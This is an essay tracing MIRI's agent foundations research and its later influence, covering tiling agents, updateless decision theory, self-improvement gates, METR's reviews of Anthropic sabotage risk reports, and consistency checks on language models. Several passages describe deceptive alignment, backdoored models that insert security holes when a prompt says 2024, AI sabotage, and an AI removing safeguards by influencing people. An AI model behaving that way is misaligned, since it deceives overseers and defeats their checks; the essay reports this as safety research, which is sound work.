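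Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, Emmy should do what she would have committed to before she saw the card. This requires that her earlier self could foresee every situation. Emmy is too small to do that, and she keeps encountering possibilities she had never considered.

People easily take the $10, so they must have some way of making decisions that these formal agents lack. Demski and Garrabrant thought the example showed a mistake in the basic concepts, and that developers who still relied on those concepts when building powerful systems would be in a bad position. They did not expect a future AI to pick up the wrong bill. They described the work as closer to science than to engineering. As MIRI had told Dewey in 2017, they were not trying to connect each problem to a particular way AI might fail.

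The research is harder to judge without such connections. If a theory is supposed to prevent a certain failure, researchers can test whether it does, but when research makes people less confused, mostly only those people can tell. Garrabrant believed that the text had not mentioned AI until an editor at MIRI worked on it.

### A course in fixed points, and a move away from them

By 2017 MIRI's work on decision theory had largely replaced proofs with probabilities and topological fixed points, because most of the recent progress on trust between agents had come from logical inductors and reflective oracles. That year Garrabrant asked whether there is a space X that maps continuously onto the space of all continuous functions from X to [0, 1]. The question combined the mathematics of self-reference with topology, since Lawvere's theorem allows such a space only if every continuous function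 from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees this. If X is a space of agents, each agent responds to the others with some probability of cooperating, and every continuous way of responding belongs to some agent. MIRI counted posing and solving a version of this "converse Lawvere problem" among its main results of 2017.

In November 2018, six years after the first workshop, Garrabrant published a set of fixed-point exercises for people who wanted to enter the field. The exercises taught as a single subject the theorems that the founders had learned one at a time. The first part leads up to the topological theorems of Brouwer and Kakutani, and the second covers the diagonalization theorems of Cantor, Lawvere and Löb. The third is about finding a fixed point by applying a function repeatedly, which always works if, for instance, each application at least halves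 the distance between any two points. MIRI recommended the exercises in its fundraiser that year as a good place to start.

Garrabrant's own research then moved on to Cartesian frames, which are about the boundary between an agent and its world. MIRI counted them among its most interesting public work of 2020. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each thing the agent might do, a column for each thing the environment might do, and the resulting world in each cell. The same set of possible worlds can fill many different tables, so researchers can compare ways of drawing the boundary instead of assuming one from the start.

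Control and observation then have exact definitions. An agent controls whether it rains if one row contains only rainy worlds and another contains only dry ones. It observes whether it rains if, for any two rows, there is a third that matches the first wherever the third is rainy and matches the second wherever the third is dry. No agent can do both. If one could, some row would match the all-dry row wherever it was rainy and the all-rainy row wherever it was dry, so each of its worlds would be both rainy and dry. This is the old argument in which an agent does the opposite of whatever is predicted, but here the agent doesn't need to refer to its own code.

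Finite factored sets, from 2021, have even less to do with self-reference. Garrabrant used them to infer which of two things comes first. Suppose a first digit is 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, and a second digit matches it 90% of the time whatever the first one is. Two independent factors then determine both digits: the first digit, and whether the digits match. The first digit depends on only one factor and the second digit depends on both, so the first digit comes earlier by Garrabrant's definition. This order can be inferred from the data without any record of time. Whether the digits match is independent of the first digit but not of the second, since they match in about 97% of cases where the second digit is 1 and in only 69% where it is 0.

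Garrabrant later said that agent foundations had focused on reflection in 2014, then on embeddedness, and then on abstraction. He estimated that about four researchers at MIRI had worked publicly on these subjects at any one time.

### Why MIRI let the team go

When MIRI scaled back its secret program in 2020, it kept supporting agent foundations on a small scale while Soares and Yudkowsky looked, without success, for a better plan. In 2023 MIRI instead made policy and communications its main work, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive that year, gave two reasons. MIRI's leaders had less hope than before that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-4 had impressed them. They had also found the public and politicians more willing to listen than they expected. An article by Yudkowsky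 in *Time*, calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week.

One MIRI staff member recorded a dissent, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that its experience in agent foundations could help regulators and scientists reason about safety standards.

In June 2024 MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it become an independent group that raised its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. A MIRI employee explained that the leadership as a whole did not have enough hope in the research to keep supporting it, though the employee was glad the research existed.

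Some readers on LessWrong found this hard to understand. A pause on AI is useful only if people use the extra time, and these readers thought the obvious use was to work on problems like these. The objection is strong, because MIRI's stated reason for losing hope in technical research was that time was running out, and a pause would provide more of it. Yudkowsky and Soares had a partial answer, which was that people should first find ways to make humans more intelligent, then leave AI alignment to them. But one critic pointed out that those people would presumably want as much earlier work as possible to start from. MIRI's decision makes more sense as a judgment about this particular research, which its leaders no longer expected to succeed, than as a consequence of wanting a pause.

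### After MIRI

The researchers did not move to a new institution together. Demski wrote in August 2024 that he had been out of work for a little over a month. He had spent much of his research time that year discussing the team's future, and then looking for jobs and grants. He opened a Patreon page so that members of the public could fund his work, but did not expect it to become his main income. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue his work, so he planned to return to tiling agents and to do more of his research in the open.

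One supporter of the team had drafted an open letter urging MIRI to keep it. After talking with the researchers, the supporter decided that they would be better off in their own organization, setting their own agendas and controlling their own budget. This led to the Agent Foundations Field Network, or AFFINE, which applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. It received relatively small amounts, and most of the researchers kept applying for money separately. The team had not agreed on a leader or a shared agenda, and some of its friends thought that an umbrella organization for independent researchers suited this kind of work better.

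MIRI has not reversed its decision. It began 2026 with a communications team, a team that drafts proposals for an international agreement, and a small amount of technical alignment research. Its 2026 budget was about $8 million. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, after Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller. When a potential donor asked which of MIRI's past projects had been clear successes, one employee, speaking personally, named the book and the agent foundations team.

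## 2018 to 2026: trust in successors without formal proof

The agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft acted only on proofs, so Löb's theorem kept them from trusting their successors. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician then at Oxford, pointed out in April 2013 that the theorem does not hold for agents that act on probabilities.

If F is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, Peano arithmetic cannot prove "if F is provable, then F", because that would amount to proving its own consistency. But a reasoner can prove "if I give F a probability of at least 90%, then F" if it is certain of not-F and knows that its probabilities for F and not-F add up to 1. It can then refute the condition, and a conditional with a false condition is true. If Löb's theorem applied to probabilities, the reasoner would also have to prove F, and it does not.

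Under Christiano's reflection principle, Löb's argument fails at condition D3, the step from □A to □□A. The principle lets a reasoner be certain of its own probabilities only to within some margin. This margin can be arbitrarily small, but the last steps of the argument require it to be zero.

### What a logical inductor can trust

In 2018 Sam Eisenstat of MIRI used logical induction to show that an agent with limited computing power can trust its own later choices to some extent. Diffractor, a pseudonymous LessWrong contributor, wrote up the proof and the difficulties it exposed.

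The agent chooses between two actions every day. A known formula assigns a utility to the whole infinite sequence of its actions, with later actions mattering less and less. A logical inductor estimates the utility of each action, assuming the agent will make all its later choices itself, and the agent takes the action with the higher estimate. Suppose the agent could instead let another program make some fixed number of its next choices, such as ten. Eisenstat proved that the estimated gain from doing so eventually shrinks to zero or becomes negative, even after rescaling to make small late differences count.

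The proof extends the agent's trust one day at a time. The agent is designed to prefer its own choice today. An inductor's current estimates match what it expects its later estimates to be, so the agent can also foresee that it will prefer its own choice tomorrow, and so on.

The theorem applies only if the agent can work out the other program's choices in advance. It therefore does not cover a program that reacts to what it observes or one as powerful as the agent, which are the successors that matter most. The trust also does not extend to a growing number of steps. Diffractor compared the agent to a swimmer who wants to reach an island that keeps receding. The swimmer believes that anyone who kept swimming would get there, but has a slight doubt about continuing at each stroke, and so stays on land.

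Logical inductors also make poor predictions about actions they never take, because they get no feedback on them, and rewriting one's own code is usually such an action. Some environments also give an agent a good reason to change. If an environment predicts what this kind of agent will do and penalizes exactly that behavior, the agent would do better as another kind of agent. Tiling results therefore have to assume that the environment is in some sense fair.

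Diffractor tried to prove a more general theorem and found that fairness is not enough. Suppose an agent is rewarded for doing the hamster dance but is unsure of the steps, which another program knows. The agent can stay in control if it can compute that program's next move and copy it; otherwise, it should hand over control. Diffractor's proof assumes that the agent can always copy the move. The proof also relies on equalities that logical inductors satisfy only in the limit, and it fails if the agent sometimes explores by acting at random. But without exploration, the agent's estimates for unusual actions become unreliable.

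### "Understanding Trust"

Demski returned to the subject after leaving MIRI. He had lost interest in proving that every action is safe, and thought expected utility was a better way to describe agents. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust between agents: one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. This definition covers an AI's trust in its later self, people's trust in an AI, and an AI's willingness to let people shut it down.

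Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), so they judge actions by the beliefs they had before observing anything. The standard decision theories do not tile. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, for example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. An agent that updates its beliefs will refuse to pay once it sees heads, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. A UDT agent pays on heads, so it has no need to rewrite itself.

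The theory has two versions. If u is utility and E is the expected value under the agent's original beliefs, they are:

- UDT 1.0: after observing o, take the action a that maximizes E(u | my response to o is a).
- UDT 1.1: adopt the policy π that maximizes E(u | my policy is π), where a policy specifies a response to every possible observation.

An agent using UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. A UDT 1.0 agent that expects its other choice to be red will press red. A UDT 1.1 agent compares whole policies, so it presses green both times.

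It is easy to prove that UDT 1.1 tiles if, as Demski and colleagues assume, the environment responds only to the agent's outward behavior. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is then a policy without it that behaves the same way and does equally well, so self-modification is never strictly better. But this agent chooses all its responses in one enormous calculation, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it cannot predict.

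The theorem for UDT 1.0 is more interesting because the agent does not know its later choices. Each self-modification may change only one response, and may not force a further modification. Suppose that after observing o, the agent considers a modification m that would make it respond to another observation, o′, with action b. The proof has five steps:

1. Modifying itself is worth as much as merely pretending to, given that it would respond to o′ with b anyway. (This is the fairness assumption.)
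2. That combination is worth no more than the best possible pair of an ordinary action now and a response to o′.
3. By assumption, the agent expects to do at least this well if it takes a suitable ordinary action now and responds to o′ with whatever a search for the best pair would select.
4. By a further assumption, the agent would select the same response if it considered o′ alone.
5. The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, so it already expects to give that response. Its best ordinary action is therefore worth at least as much as m.

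The agent trusts its later self because it knows the rule that self will follow. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had wanted this kind of argument. However, the conclusion is only that self-modification never looks strictly better to the agent, which may still be indifferent to it.

Demski and colleagues call their results sketches and acknowledge a limitation in the third step. It is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, which a reasoner with limited computing power generally cannot do. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows for an error in this estimate. If the error is at most ε, self-modification can look better by at most ε. The follow-up also gives conditions under which the average error approaches zero as the agent learns.

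UDT also depends heavily on the agent's original beliefs, and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so the agent should be able to use what it later works out. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of the coin puzzle in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and should refuse to pay if the chance of heads is above 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay. The agent should treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, but nobody has yet found a version of logical induction that does this.

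### Can a program decide which changes to accept?

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether any automatic gate can decide which updates to accept, leaving aside the agent's trust in itself. The gate is a program that always halts with yes or no, which in practice could be a set of tests or an AI reviewer.

In the simplest case, a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. The current program, p, outputs 0. The proposed replacement, q, runs the gate on whether q should replace p, then outputs whichever value makes the gate's answer wrong. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no improvement on p. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and would have been an improvement.

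To test this, q needs its own code, which Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem provides. The theorem says that for any computable transformation f of programs, some program e behaves exactly like f(e). This is another fixed-point theorem, and Moser and colleagues use it much as Gödel used the diagonal lemma. They conclude that no gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else.

A weaker gate would only have to find one improvement among many proposals whenever they include one. This fails too, because the program that generates the proposals can include a proposal that depends on the gate's choice. Letting the gate toss coins and err with a probability of at most one third doesn't help either. A second program could work through every possible sequence of tosses and give the more likely answer, which would make it a perfect gate of the kind already ruled out. Keeping the gate's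 code secret makes a program like q harder to find, but q still exists.

These results assume that programs may run for any length of time and that the gate must work for every possible proposal. If the score counts only what a program does within T steps, and the number of proposals is limited, the gate can run them all. A candidate that uses the same trick must run the gate inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it scores 0. The theorems also do not apply to a gate that consults people. The impossibility concerns two guarantees at once, which makes it less serious for safety than it sounds. A gate can still be safe if it wrongly rejects some improvements, though it may be slow.

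A second result in the paper is more worrying and does not depend on self-reference. Suppose a program can solve ten tasks, but none within the gate's time limit, so its measured score is 0. Each update lets the program solve one of these tasks within the limit but makes it unable to solve another of the slow ones. After five updates, its measured score has risen to 5, but it can solve only five tasks in total. The gate's verdict on the measured score was correct each time. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

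### How developers judge a new model

AI systems now do much of the work on their successors. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, disagreed.

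People test a new model, monitor its behavior, and argue in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable; no developer asks a model to prove that its successor is sound. Engineers call such a written argument, together with its evidence, a safety case. Anthropic publishes similar documents as risk reports. In a summer 2025 report, the company argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic also argued that this conclusion would hold for future models within certain limits. This second argument resembles a parent system's general argument about its successors, except that people made it and it rests on evidence instead of proof.

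METR reviews unredacted versions of these reports. METR (2026) found that a February report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, however, METR concluded that another February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size, the framing of its questions, and the difficulty people have judging how much AI helps them.

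The next such report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building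 AI* (2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may not extend to messier work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the following year.

Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was redacted.

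### Which of the original premises have held up

MIRI's early work assumed an AI that designs changes to its own code and adopts each one because of its predicted effects. So far, AI has not developed this way. An AI system may write training software and run experiments, but the successor is a newly trained network, and people decide whether to use it. No one can read that network's decision rule the way the parent agent in the 2013 draft could read its successor's.

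One of Demski's readers therefore suggested working on systems whose learning algorithm stays fixed even as the trained system becomes more capable, as is largely the case in current deep learning. Demski answered that until someone understands what such an algorithm produces, nobody can rule out that the result contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. He and his co-authors also note that an AI could remove its safeguards by influencing people, without editing any code. The question of trust therefore remains relevant, but these arguments do not show that the existing theorems apply to neural networks.

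The other premise, that errors may compound across generations, still holds. Yudkowsky was thinking of up to a billion rewrites, whereas developers release a few major models a year. But if each generation had an independent 1% chance of a serious, lasting flaw that nobody noticed, the chance of at least one such flaw in 20 generations would be about 18%. Developers cannot show that the risk is even that low. The flaws may also not be independent, because a weakness in the tests can let the same problem through every time, especially if older models help train and evaluate newer ones.

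People can also find a flaw in one generation and correct it in the next, which Yudkowsky's simple calculation left out. Whether they do depends partly on how much time they have. At twice the earlier pace, Anthropic's models would have advanced as far during METR's eleven-week assessment as they once did in five months. Moser and colleagues' invented example of ten tasks shows that losses can build up even when every update passes its test, but it doesn't measure what happens to real models.

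### Proofs written by AI

Formal proof may become relevant again because AI has greatly reduced the work it takes. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had written machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. AI agents also did most of the writing when Duclaux and colleagues formally checked their results about programs like FairBot. A proof checker verifies every step, so people can rely on such a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it.

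The properties people prove about software are very different from the one MIRI cared about. For example, a program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes outside the memory it is allowed to use. The rules of the programming language define what every instruction does to memory, so this property has an exact meaning. A prover can also show that each function stays within its bounds whenever its inputs meet certain conditions, and then show that the rest of the program only passes it inputs that meet those conditions.

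"This agent keeps its goals" has no comparable definition. Soares and Fallenstein's diamond-making agent already had this problem, and a neural network does not even contain a formula for its goal. One could prove that the software running the network is memory-safe, but the proof would apply equally to a harmless network and to one that deceives its users, because the software performs the same operations whatever numbers the network contains.

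Goals also concern the world outside the computer, so a proof about them would need a correct description of that world. A successor, unlike a software library, might also judge other programs and hand control to them. Proving it safe would then require showing that its judgment was reliable in cases nobody had foreseen. If the successor reasoned by proof in the same theory as the prover, the Löbian obstacle would return.

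Proof looks more promising for the software around a model. Engineers might prove that the program confining a model never gives it network access. If the hardware worked and the definition of access was right, the guarantee would hold however capable the model became. Moser and colleagues show that a rule that accepts only updates with proofs must reject infinitely many real improvements. This limit matters little for a confinement program, because engineers can keep rewriting it until they find a version they can prove correct.

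## What other researchers took from the program

Later researchers could use a theorem or definition from agent foundations, keep the program's vocabulary after dropping its mathematics, or leave the program for other work. Only the first is good evidence that the results themselves were useful. If someone gives up logic for machine learning and succeeds there, that success is little evidence of whether the logic was useful.

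### Betting against language models

Garrabrant and colleagues required that no efficient trader be able to make unlimited profit from a good reasoner's probabilities. Researchers now test language models in a similar way. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for mistakes in systems that may be too capable for people to grade. People may not know the correct evaluation of a chess position, but an engine that gives opposite evaluations of two equivalent boards must be wrong about at least one. In another test, an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record.

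Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, score such inconsistencies by the profit they allow. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a party will win an election and a 60% chance that it won't. These forecasts become the opening prices of two bets, and a trader may change both prices. If a bet wins, moving its price from p to p′ earns the trader log(p′/p) dollars, which is a loss if p′ is lower. If the bet loses, the same formula applies to 1 − p and 1 − p′. The trader does best by moving the prices to about 45 and 55 cents:

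- If the party wins, the trader loses about 11 cents on the first bet and gains about 12 on the second.
- If the party loses, the trader gains about 10 cents on the first bet and loses about 9 on the second.

The trader makes about 1 cent either way, so the score is 0.01. Forecasts of 50% and 51% would score only about 0.0001. If trades did not move the prices, the trader could repeat any sure profit forever, and every inconsistency would look equally bad.

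Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks of this kind to a range of models. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the check in the example on more than half of the question pairs. A pair counted as a failure if the model's two forecasts were at least as inconsistent as 50% and 60%. Less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate, but this depended on the check. For a check on conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the check in the example, it was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second.

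Removing an inconsistency did not reliably make a model more accurate or more consistent on other checks. A model can pass several of the checks by answering 50% to everything.

The link to logical induction is only a resemblance. Paleka and colleagues credit Dutch book arguments and Robin Hanson's work on prediction markets, and they do not cite Garrabrant, though Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, one of the two lead authors, knew the framework from having co-written *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*. The logical induction criterion concerns what a reasoner does over unlimited time and allows errors on any single day, whereas a consistency check measures how badly a model contradicts itself now, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on it.

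Dragonevskiy (2026) writes in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that he borrows the intuition of bounded traders from logical induction and applies it at a scale where a model can learn. His traders can combine bets on only a few related statements, because checking a whole set of beliefs for consistency is computationally intractable.

One of his theorems suggests that ordinary training can produce inconsistency. For example, half of a model's training text might come from an author who asserts a claim and half from an author who denies it in a different style. A model that predicts this text perfectly might give the claim an 80% chance when the question is in the first author's style and 20% when it is in the second's. A trader could then buy a bet on the claim from the model at 20 cents and sell it back at 80. The model correctly uses style to predict who is writing, but a user's wording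 is not evidence about whether the claim is true.

Dragonevskiy found that betting against models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters could yield guaranteed profits of up to 15 cents per dollar staked when he changed the format of a question or negated it. Training the models against a trader reduced the profit from negation about a hundredfold, but half of the runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a term that rewarded calibration fixed this without reducing accuracy, though the largest model became consistent partly by being almost certain of most answers. This is the clearest case of a later experiment using an idea from the program, but it comes from a single author who lists no institution. He took the idea of a limited trader, while his proofs rely on older mathematics about Dutch books.

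### Heuristic arguments

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit where he returned to a question close to logical uncertainty. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked how a program could recognize a good argument that falls short of proof.

Their main example is about twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. Among the numbers up to N, about one in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold for about one number in (ln N)², and there would be infinitely many twin primes. Someone can overturn this estimate by pointing out a connection between the two statements. For example, the same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but every such pair contains an even number, and 2 is the only even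 prime. For twin primes, the known corrections only raise the estimate by about 30%.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted a "heuristic estimator", a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of heuristic arguments and returns a best guess at the quantity's value. A proof checker, by contrast, can't confirm a claim without a complete proof. They listed six properties that an estimator should have and knew of no program that had them all.

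Christiano, Neyman and Xu considered logical induction and explained why it was not what they needed. A logical inductor would not raise its probability that there are infinitely many twin primes just because someone showed it an argument for that conclusion. It would give weight to arguments of this type only after they had led to accurate predictions in other cases. Christiano, Neyman and Xu thought work on logical induction might help clarify the standards for an estimator but did not provide an estimator.

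The next paper came closer to MIRI's old subject. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, proposed that an estimator should be unable to predict its own errors. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. A digit is 4.5 on average, so before any calculation the best estimate of Y is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5. Before seeing that proof, the estimator should expect its later estimate to be 90, since otherwise it should already have changed its estimate. If G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y given the arguments Π, and Π′ is a subset of Π, the condition is

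G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

A logical inductor's prices approach a similar condition over time. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance but say they want to deduce an estimate from the structure of a problem, whereas a logical inductor learns which methods have done well so far.

Self-reference also caused a problem here, because the condition is about G's estimates of its own output. A program could satisfy it by recognizing questions of this form and repeating its current estimate, without getting any better at estimating. Christiano and colleagues tried to replace the condition with one about average errors over many problems, but concluded this was unlikely to work.

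ARC has since applied related methods to neural networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple networks with random weights. The usual way to estimate such a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. The paper's method instead starts with a statistical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. The description includes averages, and can also include how pairs of values vary together and then relationships among three or more values.

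For networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling did with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers the error was 10 to 100 times lower, and with eight the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

The method could help with safety by estimating the probability of rare events. It estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 to within about 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, which would usually include no examples of the event. If developers could do this for real models, they could train a model to avoid a catastrophic action that it had never taken in a test. So far, the method has good guarantees only for random networks, not for the trained networks that matter for safety. When the researchers used it to train a small network, it was slightly less efficient than the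 standard method.

Wu and colleagues trace their technique to the 2022 paper and do not cite logical induction. ARC's work therefore continues Christiano's interest in estimating what would take too much computation to calculate, but it uses different mathematics.

### Where the people went

Christiano had his largest effect on AI practice through "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", a 2017 paper he wrote with Leike, Amodei and others, which did not draw on his work on self-reference. He led the research, according to METR's short profile, *Paul Christiano*. In the paper's method, people compare pairs of examples of a system's behavior. A second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the system then trains to do what the second model rates highly. Versions of this method became a standard part of training language models.

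Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, he said he left largely to do more conceptual and theoretical work. He evidently still thought theory was worthwhile, but he did not return to the Löbian obstacle or reflective oracles. ARC also started the evaluation project that became METR. Christiano later worked on testing AI models for the US government, and in September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board.

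Leike also moved from theory to practice. After his thesis on AIXI and the grain of truth problem, he worked on human feedback at DeepMind and then led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic. Critch moved to a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, where he kept studying programs that read each other's code, and he founded a nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Taylor worked independently after leaving MIRI, and later worked with Leike again to repair their result on the grain of truth problem. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley. He had doubted MIRI's approach since 2013, so his career can hardly be credited to the program.

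People from this history helped build the field in which Paleka and colleagues work, but mostly with other methods. The reference list of Paleka and colleagues includes two papers that Christiano co-wrote, five that Steinhardt co-wrote, and a report on long-range forecasting by Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, but none of MIRI's mathematics. One of the papers is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), co-written by, among others, all four of the technical advisors who reviewed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy that year. Critch's nonprofit paid for part of the project by Paleka and colleagues.

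### A vocabulary for trained systems

A more widely used set of ideas came from "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), which Garrabrant wrote with Evan Hubinger, the lead author, and three others. The paper expanded on the problem that Garrabrant and Demski called subsystem alignment, in which training produces a program with goals of its own. It named such a program a "mesa-optimizer" and called the task of giving it the intended goal "inner alignment". It also described "deceptive alignment", in which a system behaves well during training so that its developers will not change its goals.

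These terms spread because researchers could look for the corresponding behavior in neural networks. In 2024 Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, and his colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, though the experiment did not show that ordinary training produces it.

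The 2019 paper, which contributed a hypothesis and a set of distinctions, is the best example of agent foundations reaching machine learning labs. None of the experiments needed Löb's theorem or a fixed-point argument, but they support Soares's claim that clearer concepts can be valuable even without theorems.

### Recruiting mathematicians

MIRI had hoped that well-defined problems would attract mathematicians. Levine is more direct in his 2026 survey, saying that its purpose is to recruit mathematicians to AI safety. He asks them to consider which theorems deserve the effort, and calls this the "civic" stance, as opposed to doing mathematics for its beauty or using AI to produce more of it.

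The technical part of the survey begins with FairBot and Löb's theorem. Levine writes that he found the cooperation result deeply surprising. The result makes a good introduction because a mathematician can follow the proof without knowing anything about neural networks. Each section ends with an open problem for readers who are new to AI safety.

Self-reference is central to only one of the survey's four subjects. The others are agents and their models of the world, the concepts that networks learn, and how training selects one solution over another. The questions in the section on agents are much like MIRI's, but the answers often rely on other tools.

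In one theorem there, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt use Judea Pearl's theory of causation to show that a sufficiently adaptable agent's choices reveal its model of the world. Suppose an agent must choose between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one works. An experimenter varies the probability of the condition and notes the probability at which the agent switches treatments. At that point both treatments must look equally good to the agent, which gives an equation for its beliefs about their effects. The same section mentions work by Eisenstat, formerly of MIRI, on how an agent's concepts arise from its predictions.

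The ILIAD conferences, which began in Berkeley in 2024, also bring mathematicians into alignment research. They cover both agent foundations and newer mathematical work on how neural networks learn.

In academia, the program's results have fit most naturally into the study of cooperation between AI agents. Howard and Tennenholtz had studied players that read each other's code before MIRI did, so MIRI shares the credit with them. Oesterheld and Conitzer, at Carnegie Mellon University, kept FairBot's purpose but mostly replaced proof with simulation. They have also studied how people who delegate a game to AI agents could change the agents' options or incentives without leaving anyone worse off, even if nobody can predict how the agents will play. Duclaux and colleagues still use Löb's theorem.

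### Reading the pattern

Leading developers' safety plans rely on methods that do not depend on any theorem from agent foundations. The arguments that METR reviewed at Anthropic rested on evidence about how models behave and how people use them. The approach to safety that Google DeepMind described at length in 2025 relied on AI-assisted oversight, more robust training, monitoring and access controls. Fixing flawed rewards and building better graders do not depend on such theorems either, and the summary accompanying Patel (2026), an interview titled *Paul Christiano*, lists them as the methods expected to help with the next few generations of models.

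Citation counts would overstate how much other researchers took from the program. Dragonevskiy cites logical induction and builds on it, but both of ARC's papers on heuristic estimators cite it to explain how their own aim differs.

In 2017, Dewey doubted that theories like AIXI offer much beyond inspiration. The record since then supports that doubt. Nine years later, most of the program's influence outside its own subject is still inspiration, and the people who changed how companies train models did so after turning to other methods.

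Defenders can argue that the program drew capable people to AI safety early, though nobody knows whether Christiano, for instance, would have worked on it otherwise. Recruitment is a reasonable argument for having funded MIRI, and Open Philanthropy partly made that argument in 2016, but it would apply equally if the theorems had been about something else.

Defenders of the mathematics itself have to rely more on uses it might have in the future. Basic research can take decades to become useful, and developers can neglect a problem without having solved it. ARC's repeated attempts to define a good estimate also suggest that logical uncertainty is still an active research topic, even for someone who found the existing theory insufficient.

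The harder question for this defense is now how much time is left. In 2019, Christiano disagreed with MIRI's researchers partly because he saw no good evidence for confident pessimism about AI (Bergal, 2019, *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*). In 2026, he described a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). If he is right, a theory that needs decades to become useful will arrive too late, unless AI systems can develop it much faster than people have.
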